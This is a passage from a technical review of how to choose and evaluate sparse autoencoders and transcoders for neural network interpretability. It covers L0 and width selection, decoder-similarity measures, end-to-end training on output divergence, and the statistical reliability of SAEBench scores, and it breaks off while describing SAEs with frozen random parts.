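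A width chosen by task performance can mislead anyone who treats the resulting level of detail as a fact about the network. Suppose the crow and gull classifier uses only the wings, but a wide SAE has two latents in place of a single one for dark wings, one for dark wings over water and one for dark wings on land. Removing either latent where it is active would change the answer from crow to gull, so an intervention test would seem to confirm both. To discover that the background doesn't affect the answer, the researcher would have to change the wings and the background separately.

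### What happens when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of L0 are incorrect. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which instead suggests that L0, like width, is a matter of preference.

They built a toy model with 50 known features, each a direction at right angles to all the others in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector is a sum of the features active at that moment, 11 on average, so the true L0 is 11. Features tend to occur together or apart, as concepts do in language. They trained SAEs with 50 latents on 15 million of these vectors. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many correct latents along with some mixtures of features, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

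The correct dictionary, built by hand and also restricted to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88 on 100,000 samples, while the trained SAE with the wrong latents had an error of 2.73. Choosing the one with the lower error at equal sparsity would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

A small example shows why mixing pays. Suppose 40% of photographs show dark wings alone, 40% show dark wings and water, and 20% show neither. Each feature has strength one when present, and only one latent may be active. A latent that points exactly at "dark wings" rebuilds the first group perfectly but misses the water in the second, so its average error is

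0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

If the latent instead mixes wings and water in the ratio six to four, it does slightly worse on wings alone and much better on wings with water:

0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154

Training therefore tilts the latent toward water. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove, for a simplified SAE, that the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum if some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows. They also started an SAE at the correct solution for a model with five features and a true L0 of 2. With the SAE's L0 set to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution.

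How the features mix depends on their correlation in the data. Each latent picks up a positive component of features that often occur with its own, and a negative component of those that rarely do. The researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter". Editing a mixed latent changes several features at once, which makes an intervention test hard to interpret.

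Starting training with too low an L0 can also do lasting harm. In one experiment, many latents remained wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11, but the SAE recovered the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11. If L0 has to change during training, it is safer to lower it to the target than to raise it.

The right L0 also depends on the width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were active at once on average. Some mixing remained at that L0 because the SAE was too narrow. A researcher who changes the width should therefore search for the best L0 again.

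### The decoder-similarity measure and the probing peak

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs neither labels nor a list of true features. If many latents have absorbed a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For an SAE with w latents and directions d₁ to d_w, the measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

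c_dec = [2 / (w(w − 1))] × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs with i < j

For example, if two perpendicular directions each take on 0.3 of a shared third direction, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. This still roughly held when the 50 true features had only 40 dimensions to share and therefore overlapped.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. They measured c_dec, which needs no labels, and sparse probing performance on more than 100 labelled tasks. In both models, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Probing performance peaked at about the same L0, in the elbow of the curve just before this rise, so the two measures gave similar settings.

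This is good evidence that a task score can point to a sound L0. A plausible reason is that a low L0 damages nearly all latents, which worsens probes for very different concepts and so lowers the average over a hundred tasks. Mixing features in one latent might help a single-latent probe for a particular label, if two cues together predict the label better than either does alone, but it is unlikely to help with a hundred unrelated labels at once.

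The evidence has weaknesses too. In the toy model, the correct L0 was at the minimum of c_dec. In layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum lies in a long, shallow stretch of the curve, so L0 is chosen at the elbow instead, which is a looser rule. In layer 12, the minimum was at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs, which apply one activation threshold to all latents, and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent. JumpReLU SAEs also kept much more of their probing performance at high L0.

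There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed purer than at 200, but the distribution of their responses had an extra hump at high values. The researchers suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend using c_dec alongside tests such as sparse probing, mainly to rule out L0s that are clearly wrong, especially low ones. They examined only a few layers and assume that features are directions in activation space, which may not be true of all features.

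Neither c_dec nor probing performance measures whether later layers use a latent, so an L0 near 200 may give cleaner latents that those layers don't use.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is roughly 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed, across various models, have an L0 below 100. If their estimate also holds for other models, many published analyses rely on latents that mix concepts.

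### Choosing among SAEs for 113 probing tasks

The probing tasks in those sweeps come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a larger test of whether SAEs help with probing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a news headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a small classifier to them. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

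They began by comparing all the available SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over everything else, narrower SAEs gave only very slightly better probes. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, as did using more latents in each probe. They therefore kept three widths, of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, and used the SAE with the highest L0 at each width.

The preference for high L0 is compatible with the peak near 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found if most of the released SAEs had an L0 below that peak. Kantamneni and colleagues used one with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 193. However, the models differ in size, so their peaks may be at different L0s.

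Narrow and wide SAEs can divide up the same concept very differently, yet their average probing scores are nearly equal. If width is chosen by probing performance, the choice will therefore depend on noise or on some quirk of the tasks, much as the choice between gene lists did in the cancer study.

To test whether SAEs add anything, the researchers imagined a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each task, they fitted five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data, which was held back from training, and only then measured its AUC on separate test data. They repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. Using separate test data keeps a method's lucky validation score from inflating the reported result.

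With ample, balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered average test performance. They did not meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other.

The researchers acknowledge one leak in the procedure. They used average scores on the test data to narrow down the SAEs and the number of latents per probe. This would tend to make SAE probes look better than they are, because some of the selected settings may have scored well on those examples by chance. The researchers still found no benefit from SAEs, so the leak cannot explain their negative result.

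The advantage from selecting the best SAE was probably tiny. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent across datasets. The average over 113 datasets then has a standard error of 0.01/√113, or about 0.0009. If 20 SAEs were equally good, the highest average would exceed the true value by about 1.87 × 0.0009, or less than 0.002. Luck is also much less likely to produce a trend across many datasets than a high score on one.

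Kantamneni and colleagues' choice of layer could also have favoured the standard methods. They used layer 20 because those methods did best there, and SAE probes might have compared better at another layer. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, where the middle layer was best by only a slim margin, and again found no overall advantage for SAEs. That test used a single SAE, and its L0 of 55 may have been too low.

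They also picked L0 by task score when they compared eight SAE designs from different dates. For each design, they used the L0 with the highest average test AUC, because results at any single L0 were noisy. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. A design with more L0 values to choose from has more chances of a lucky score, so each design should get the same number of values.

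Choosing on validation data works only if those data resemble the cases that matter later. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. Translating the phrase into French lowered the AUC to 0.64. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, which English validation data could not have revealed.

A high score can also come from a quirk in the dataset. Another latent distinguished text by people from text by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often, while people's texts tended to end in a space. Like the water cue in the bird example, the latent predicts the label for a reason that has little to do with the concept. Before accepting a setting, a researcher can at least check what its highest-scoring latents respond to.

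### Description length

A researcher can also choose width and L0 together without any task, by looking for the shortest adequate description of the activations. In Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, an SAE is treated as a code for sending activations to someone else. For each input, the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. If the SAE has w latents and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

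L0 × (B + log₂ w) bits

Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same accuracy then usually requires a wider SAE, so identifying each latent takes more bits. The best setting balances these two effects. The GPT-2 figures below use seven bits for each latent's strength.

| Way of sending the activations | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| A typical SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
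| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | about 2,006 |

The paper's figure of 13,993 bits for the last row comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, one latent per text needs fewer bits than the raw activations. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because it is the only one of the three methods that loses information.

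Minimizing description length can limit feature splitting, whereas minimizing L0 always encourages it. Suppose dark wings and water each appear in half of all photographs, independently. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 1 and needs two bits to describe which latents are active, one bit per latent. An SAE with three latents, for wings alone, water alone and both together, has each latent active a quarter of the time. Its L0 is lower, at 0.75, but its description length is about 2.43 bits, so minimizing description length favors the SAE with separate latents for wings and water.

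If the two features usually occur together, the preference reverses. Suppose 45% of photographs show both, 5% show only wings, 5% show only water and 45% show neither. The three latents now take about 1.57 bits to encode, less than the two bits for separate latents. The photographs have changed but the network has not, so even a classifier that handles wings and water separately would get a combined latent. This criterion therefore describes regularities in the data and not necessarily steps in the computation.

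To apply the method, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix an acceptable error, train SAEs with different widths and L0 that all meet it, and keep the one with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE this selected had latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments. Strokes seem the most sensible way to divide up a digit, but this is a visual judgement about simple images, and the researchers did not run such a search on a language model.

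The method takes a lot of compute because it requires SAEs to be compared at equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this requirement also means the method cannot be used to pick L0 at a fixed width, since changing L0 changes the error. The result also depends on what error is considered acceptable. In their toy model, the incorrect SAE reached an error of 2.73 with an L0 of 5, and the correct dictionary would need a higher L0 to match it. If 2.73 were the acceptable error, the formula would favour the incorrect SAE.

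### Consistency across seeds

Another test is to train the same SAE several times from different random starting points, or seeds, and see whether the latents agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report this routinely. They pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible, and then take the average:

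consistency = (1 / w) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ in the other SAE. A score of 1 means that the two SAEs found the same directions.

TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, had a consistency of 0.80 with 16,384 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M. This was the highest consistency among the settings tried, so the value for an arbitrary setting could be lower. Common latents were much more stable than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the 33 most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the 127 least active.

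Paired latents with more similar directions also had more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs closest in direction averaged 8.3 and the furthest apart averaged 1.7. A researcher who wants to base an argument on one latent can therefore check whether it reappears in a second SAE, even if the overall score is mediocre.

Choosing the width by consistency penalises SAEs that have more latents than they need. In a synthetic test with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents. Their similarity to the true features was 0.95, but their consistency with each other was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, each SAE could represent the same feature in several acceptable ways. A low score can therefore mean that an SAE is wider than necessary, even if it has recovered every feature.

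For L0, Song and colleagues recommend trying several values and looking for a region of high consistency. In another synthetic test, with a true L0 of 8, SAEs matched the true features best when they also used 8. Too few active latents did more harm than too many, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found. If the true value is uncertain, Song and colleagues suggest erring on the high side, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. The test is weak because its activations had only eight dimensions, so any eight linearly independent directions can reconstruct them exactly.

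Comparing SAEs across seeds reveals latents that depend on the random initialization, but it cannot reveal an error that every training run makes. When L0 is too low, the training objective and the data push the SAE to mix correlated features, and both are the same for every seed. Several SAEs could therefore agree closely on the same wrong latents. Song and colleagues also warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean that L0 is too low and that the SAEs have reliably found only some of the features.

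## Training sparse autoencoders to reproduce the model's output

The SAEs in the previous section learned to reconstruct activations, and researchers used other scores only to choose between finished SAEs. A researcher can instead include output agreement in the training loss, so that the SAE learns whatever makes the model give its usual output. This guards against explanations like the water clusters, which predicted the right species but often disagreed with the classifier. But it constrains what happens between the SAE and the output much less.

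### Recovered loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To score an SAE, a researcher measures this loss with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with the activations set to zero. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) gives the usual formula:

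recovered loss = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with the SAE's reconstruction and 9.0 with the activations set to zero, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. An SAE that adds half as much loss recovers 97.5%. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that even mediocre SAEs can score well above 90%.

Recovered loss also differs slightly from output agreement, because the token that came next is a label. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 20%, and still does with the SAE in place, but now spreads the other 80% over different tokens. The loss is the same although the predictions have changed. The KL divergence detects the change because it compares the model's whole distribution p with the new distribution q:

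KL = Σ p log(p / q)

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### Three training losses

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on this divergence because squared error does not reflect what later layers use. They compared three losses on GPT-2 Small with its weights frozen. Each loss included a penalty on the sum of the codes, written here as S.

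The local loss is the standard one, with a for the activations at layer l and â for their reconstruction:

local loss = ‖a − â‖² + S

For the end-to-end loss, the researchers put â into the network in place of a, ran the remaining layers and compared the resulting output distribution ŷ with the original y:

end-to-end loss = KL(ŷ, y) + S

Nothing in this loss requires â to resemble a. The last version therefore also compares the activations at every later layer k with their original values:

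end-to-end loss with later layers = KL(ŷ, y) + S + [β / (L − l)] × Σ ‖a_k − â_k‖²

Here L is the number of layers and β sets the weight of the new term. The sum leaves out layer l so that the SAE can drop information that later layers don't use.

For comparison, Braun and colleagues picked three SAEs from layer 6 that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. The last column below gives the average length of the rebuilt activation vectors relative to the originals, excluding the first token of each text.

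| Training loss | Active latents (L0) | Latents in use | Loss increase | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 92% |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 31% |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 56% |

The end-to-end SAE needed 40% as many active latents as the local one for the same loss. At equal L0, both kinds of SAE trained to reproduce the model's output raised the loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. Poor tuning of the local SAEs probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers had chosen most of the design to suit local SAEs.

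### The different-route problem

A researcher choosing between the SAEs by recovered loss and L0 would pick the end-to-end SAE. However, it reconstructed the activations much worse than the local SAE at layer 6 and every later layer. Braun and colleagues concluded that the network may be reaching nearly the same output through different computations.

Some of the error arises because the reconstructions are shorter vectors than the original activations. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so a reconstruction with the right direction but the wrong length can have much the same effect as the original. Correcting for length reduced the errors considerably, but the end-to-end SAE still had the largest error of the three.

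As an extreme case, suppose an SAE's encoder can determine the bird classifier's eventual answer from the classifier's activations. An SAE trained only to reproduce the output could then use one latent per species, each producing activations that make the later layers give that species' usual scores. L0 would be 1 and output agreement would be close to perfect, but the SAE's description of the activations would contain nothing about wings.

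Two end-to-end SAEs trained on output alone with different random seeds also learned quite different directions, whereas two local SAEs learned similar ones, as did two trained with the later-layer term. Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same output, so a high recovered loss is only weak evidence that an SAE has found the set the network uses.

### Does the measure survive as a target?

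Braun and colleagues raise the objection from Goodhart's law themselves. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and should therefore optimise directly for measures of it, including divergence and later-layer error.

This is a good argument for wanting a low loss increase, but it doesn't show that the measure stays informative once an SAE has been trained on it. A local SAE gets a low loss increase by reconstructing the activations well, so its score is evidence of good reconstruction. The end-to-end SAE reached almost the same score with much worse reconstruction, so the loss increase became weaker evidence about the inside of the network when it was used as a training target.

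Adding the later-layer term fixed much of this. It brought the errors in later layers very close to those of the local SAE and made the latents stable across seeds, but the SAE used about nine more active latents per token. At layer 6, the reconstructed activations were still too short and often pointed in the wrong direction. At layer 10, the SAE with the extra term reproduced directions less accurately than the one without it. Braun and colleagues set β to 0.05 there, compared with 2.5 at layer 6, and they say they explored these weights very little.

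Some of the remaining error is harmless. At layer 10, the local SAE had 593 latents in a group associated with the direction in which the activations vary most, and the SAE with the later-layer term had two. The researchers replaced the activations' values along this direction with values from other texts, at every token except the first. The output barely changed. The divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading directions tested. The local SAE was therefore representing variation that the network hardly used, and output training correctly left it out.

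The term can also miss errors that matter to an explanation. Suppose one activation in the bird classifier registers dark wings, another registers a dark beak, and the next layer adds them. For a bird with dark wings and a hidden beak, the activations are (2, 0). If an SAE rebuilds them as (0, 2), the next layer computes the same total, so the divergence and all later-layer errors are zero, but the SAE's description includes a dark beak that the network never registered. Including the error at the SAE's own layer would penalize the swap, but it would also again reward the SAE for describing variation that the network doesn't use.

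### Fine-tuning on output since 2024

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as local training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) obtained most of the benefit in less time by training on squared error and adding the divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss. A very small correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of that improvement, so some of the extra loss in local SAEs seems to come from an easily corrected error. High loss is therefore weaker evidence that an SAE's latents are unimportant.

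The SAEs could still reproduce the model's output by a different route through the network. When Karvonen fine-tuned on divergence alone, the loss on new text was almost the same as when he combined divergence with squared error, but the squared error was much worse. SAEs trained on both terms from the beginning matched the fine-tuned ones on loss but did worse on several tests of whether latents match concepts. Karvonen suggests that correlated training batches may be the cause, or that the tests may give higher scores to tidy latents than to the ones the model uses.

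The weight on the divergence is another hyperparameter. Karvonen found that squared error could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the divergence, depending on the model and layer, and therefore rescaled the divergence at every step to match. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead uses a fixed weight of 0.1 and fine-tunes only the decoder. Fine-tuning only the decoder is more cautious because each latent stays active on the same inputs and only its direction can change.

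*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit a fixed SAE. Any resulting increase in recovered loss is not evidence about the original model, because the SAE now fits a different one.

### Transcoders that compensate for each other

Much of the recent work concerns transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. A researcher who replaces every MLP with a transcoder can trace a computation from latent to latent.

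In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of transcoders on the output of a four-layer language model. Transcoders in the first set received inputs from the original network, while those in the second received inputs containing the errors of the transcoders before them. They then tested each set with both kinds of input and measured the extra loss.

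| Inputs in training | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
| With errors | about 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |

A transcoder that copied its MLP exactly would do equally well in both columns. These transcoders had instead learned to compensate for one another's errors, or to depend on there being no errors. Choosing the number of active latents by the score in the training condition would not have revealed this problem. The latents were also less stable across seeds than those of transcoders trained to match each MLP, with an average similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.81.

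Training on the output can be less fragile than this. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method divides the network's weights into simple parts and trains them to preserve the output while an adversary removes parts that are supposed to be unnecessary. With the parts the method selected as relevant, the extra loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all the conditions tested. Transcoders could achieve a lower extra loss in the condition they had trained for. However, the method's divergence rose from 0.83 to 25 when the adversary had 160 steps instead of 20 to find a harmful removal. Its parts were also not very stable across seeds, although the researchers doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition.

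In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether transcoders were compensating for each other. Their transcoders describe how fine-tuning changed a model's MLPs. The training loss includes output divergence, the error in the activations at every layer, and a "bridging" term. For the bridging term, they run the original model's activations at each layer through the remaining layers of the replacement model and check the output. They also run the replacement's activations through the remaining layers of the original.

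The error in the activations is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers also used transcoders to replace only the first layers, only the last layers, or a single layer. This always changed the output less than replacing all the layers, which suggests that later transcoders were not correcting errors from earlier ones.

### When every step matches

A transcoder can use the wrong mechanism even when it is trained to reproduce the MLP's outputs. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately. When about 5% of the training data consisted of the single point (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), a transcoder learned a latent for that point. This latent gives the correct output there and is sparser than using three latents, one for each nonzero input.

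The difference appears when an input changes slightly. Suppose the latent adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to each of the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly writes (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.8, the correct output is (0.8, 1, 1), but this latent writes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Olah found that the problem largely disappeared when the transcoder was also trained to match the Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to small changes in each input. He warns that transcoders might learn to match the Jacobian without computing the output as the model does, and that a perfect match may not be desirable in real networks.

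Transcoders that write to several layers at once can represent a computation in fewer steps than the network uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network with a known algorithm. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour.

### What to measure alongside recovered loss

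Poor recovered loss is a good reason to reject a setting, but recovered loss alone is not enough to accept one. A researcher can set a limit on the extra loss, keep every setting that meets it, and use other measurements to choose among them.

The limit should apply to the loss increase and the divergence, at a stated L0, because percentages make large differences look small. In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, one version of the decomposition raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, the same loss the original model had after only 27% of its training.

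The next step is to measure the error at the SAE's own layer and at each later one, before and after correcting for length, and to compare it with the error of a locally trained SAE that has the same loss increase. Much larger errors in later layers suggest that the model is reaching its output by a different route. If the error is confined to the SAE's own layer, it can be tested as Braun and colleagues did at layer 10, by disturbing the missing direction in the original model and seeing whether the output changes.

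Reconstruction error should not be the only selection criterion either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and trained a linear map to correct the result. This matched the model's output better than transcoders did but had a much larger reconstruction error, so the choice between the two methods depends on which score is used. Comparing transcoders trained with different seeds helped show which latents corresponded to something in the network. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents, 94% of the latents that closely matched a single neuron reappeared under another seed, compared with about 9% of the rest.

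If the researcher plans to use several SAEs or transcoders together, they should also test them alone, in subsets and all at once, including combinations that did not occur in training. The researcher should also test interventions on individual latents, and keep this test out of both the training loss and the search over settings so that it remains independent evidence.

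## Whether benchmark scores can choose between sparse autoencoders

Researchers who have trained several SAEs often run a standard set of tests on them and keep the one that scores best. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend their *SAEBench*, the most widely used set, for tuning hyperparameters and selecting the best SAE for a particular task. This works only if the scores are precise enough to separate the candidates and a higher score means a better SAE.

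### The eight tests

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict which texts activate a latent from a written description of it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a small classifier predicts a label, such as the topic of a news article, from one or a few latents |
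| Feature absorption | How often a latent for a general concept stays off because a more specific latent has taken its place |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Whether forcing some latents to negative values removes knowledge of dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge |
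| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class but not the classifiers for other classes |

Sparse probing measures label accuracy, loss recovered is close to output agreement, and RAVEL and unlearning are intervention tests. SCR and TPP also change latents, but they measure the effect on small classifiers fitted to the activations rather than on the model's answers. The model's later layers never run, so neither test can show that the model uses those latents.

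Many of the scores change with L0, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each candidate at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. An SAE tested at a single L0 may outscore the others only because that L0 suits the test.

### How large a gap has to be

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the benchmark he had helped to build. He first ran each test five times on one public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the random seed. The SAE was the same every time, so any change in the score was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then two SAEs that have each been through the test once differ reliably, at the 95% level, only if the gap between them exceeds

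smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 comes from the t distribution, which is used because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. For probing with a single latent, s was 0.009, so the gap has to be at least 0.035.

Chanin also tested a narrower SAE for the same layer, with about 16,000 latents. The scores below are averages over five runs, but the thresholds apply to single runs. The thresholds are based on the wider SAE's noise.

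| Test | 65,000 latents | 16,000 latents | Smallest reliable difference | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.035 | Cannot tell |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.004 | Cannot tell |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.016 | Wider |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.004 | Wider |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.031 | Narrower |
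| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.086 | Cannot tell |

If a researcher runs the standard probing test once on each SAE and gets 0.722 and 0.756, the gap of 0.034 is too small to show which SAE is better under Chanin's rule. The rule is strict, since a gap of 0.025 would be enough if the noise level were known exactly, and the averages over five runs clearly separate the two SAEs. But the SAEs are level on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, shown in the second row. The narrower SAE's lead on the first test may therefore come from the choice of five datasets, and rerunning the test on the same five would not reveal this.

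Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Under Chanin's formula, it falls to about 2.3s with three runs and 1.5s with five, which is 0.020 and 0.013 for single-latent probing. The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, but those values don't follow from the formula. These thresholds are rules of thumb because the noise differs between SAEs by a factor of up to about two.

The thresholds apply when comparing two SAEs picked in advance. Among 20 equally good SAEs, the highest and lowest scores on single-latent probing would differ by about 0.034 on average from selection noise alone.

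### Three training runs, three winners

Rerunning a test doesn't show how much the score would change if the researcher retrained the SAE with the same settings. Chanin measured this with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested groups of latents that can each reconstruct the activations on their own. He varied one hyperparameter, the number of group sizes sampled at each training step, from one to four. He trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 12 SAEs.

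On 9 of the 34 scores he recorded, a different setting did best with each seed. These nine include single-latent probing on five datasets, and SCR and TPP with ten latents removed. A researcher who trained each version once and used one of these scores would have chosen a setting largely by chance.

The count is weak evidence by itself, because three random picks from four options all differ 38% of the time. Chanin's breakdown of the variance is stronger evidence. For single-latent probing on five datasets, the hyperparameter accounted for 5% of the variance in the score and the training seed for 71%. The rest was fluctuation between checkpoints. On 113 datasets, the hyperparameter's share rose to 27% and the seed's fell to 8%. The hyperparameter's share exceeded 20% for only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than 0.1% of the time. Four of the seven were basic measures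 such as reconstruction error.

Consistent scores can still point to different settings. Reconstruction error was best with one group size for all three seeds, while probing with five latents on 113 datasets was best with two. Training more seeds would not resolve this difference.

Chanin also followed four SAEs of two designs through training, on the assumption that a good score should rise as an SAE learns. Most scores did, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for two of them when it removed ten latents, its standard setting.

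A falling score doesn't prove that the test is flawed, because some properties of SAEs do get worse with training. The post announcing *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that feature absorption increases with training time. Absorption spreads a concept over more latents, which makes it harder to remove by deleting a few. Chanin needed data with known features to find out whether the tests or the SAEs were at fault.

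### Scores against a known dictionary

He used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and trained 35 SAEs on them with five designs and seven L0s. To measure true quality, he paired latents with true directions and averaged the cosine similarities, much as Song and colleagues do when they compare two SAEs. He calculated the rank correlation between each test score and true quality. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs correctly, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse.

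| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Probing tracked the true dictionary best, with a correlation of up to 0.87. But it saturates, and with 16 latents nearly every SAE could detect single features with more than 99% accuracy, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore help to reject a poor SAE but is little help in choosing the best of several good ones.

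With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary built by hand scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On other versions of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR score and SAE quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though Chanin trained only five SAEs on each. He advises against using either SCR or TPP.

Probing performance correlated less well, at most about 0.5, with a second measure of quality, which checks whether latents are active on the right inputs. The classifier learns its own cut-off for each latent, so a latent that is weakly active on many irrelevant inputs doesn't lower the probing score. For the same reason, the peak in probing performance near an L0 of 200 is probably better evidence against low values than against high ones.

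Reconstruction can also fail to separate good SAEs from bad ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs by training them on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, with the width and L0 set to their true values. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

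Artificial activations do not feed into later layers, so even a perfect correlation here would not show that a test identifies the features a real network uses.

### SAEs with random parts

The same researchers tested how well an SAE can score if part of it never learns. They trained ordinary SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and built three restricted versions of each. In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the soft-frozen version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and the SAE learns only activation thresholds and directions.

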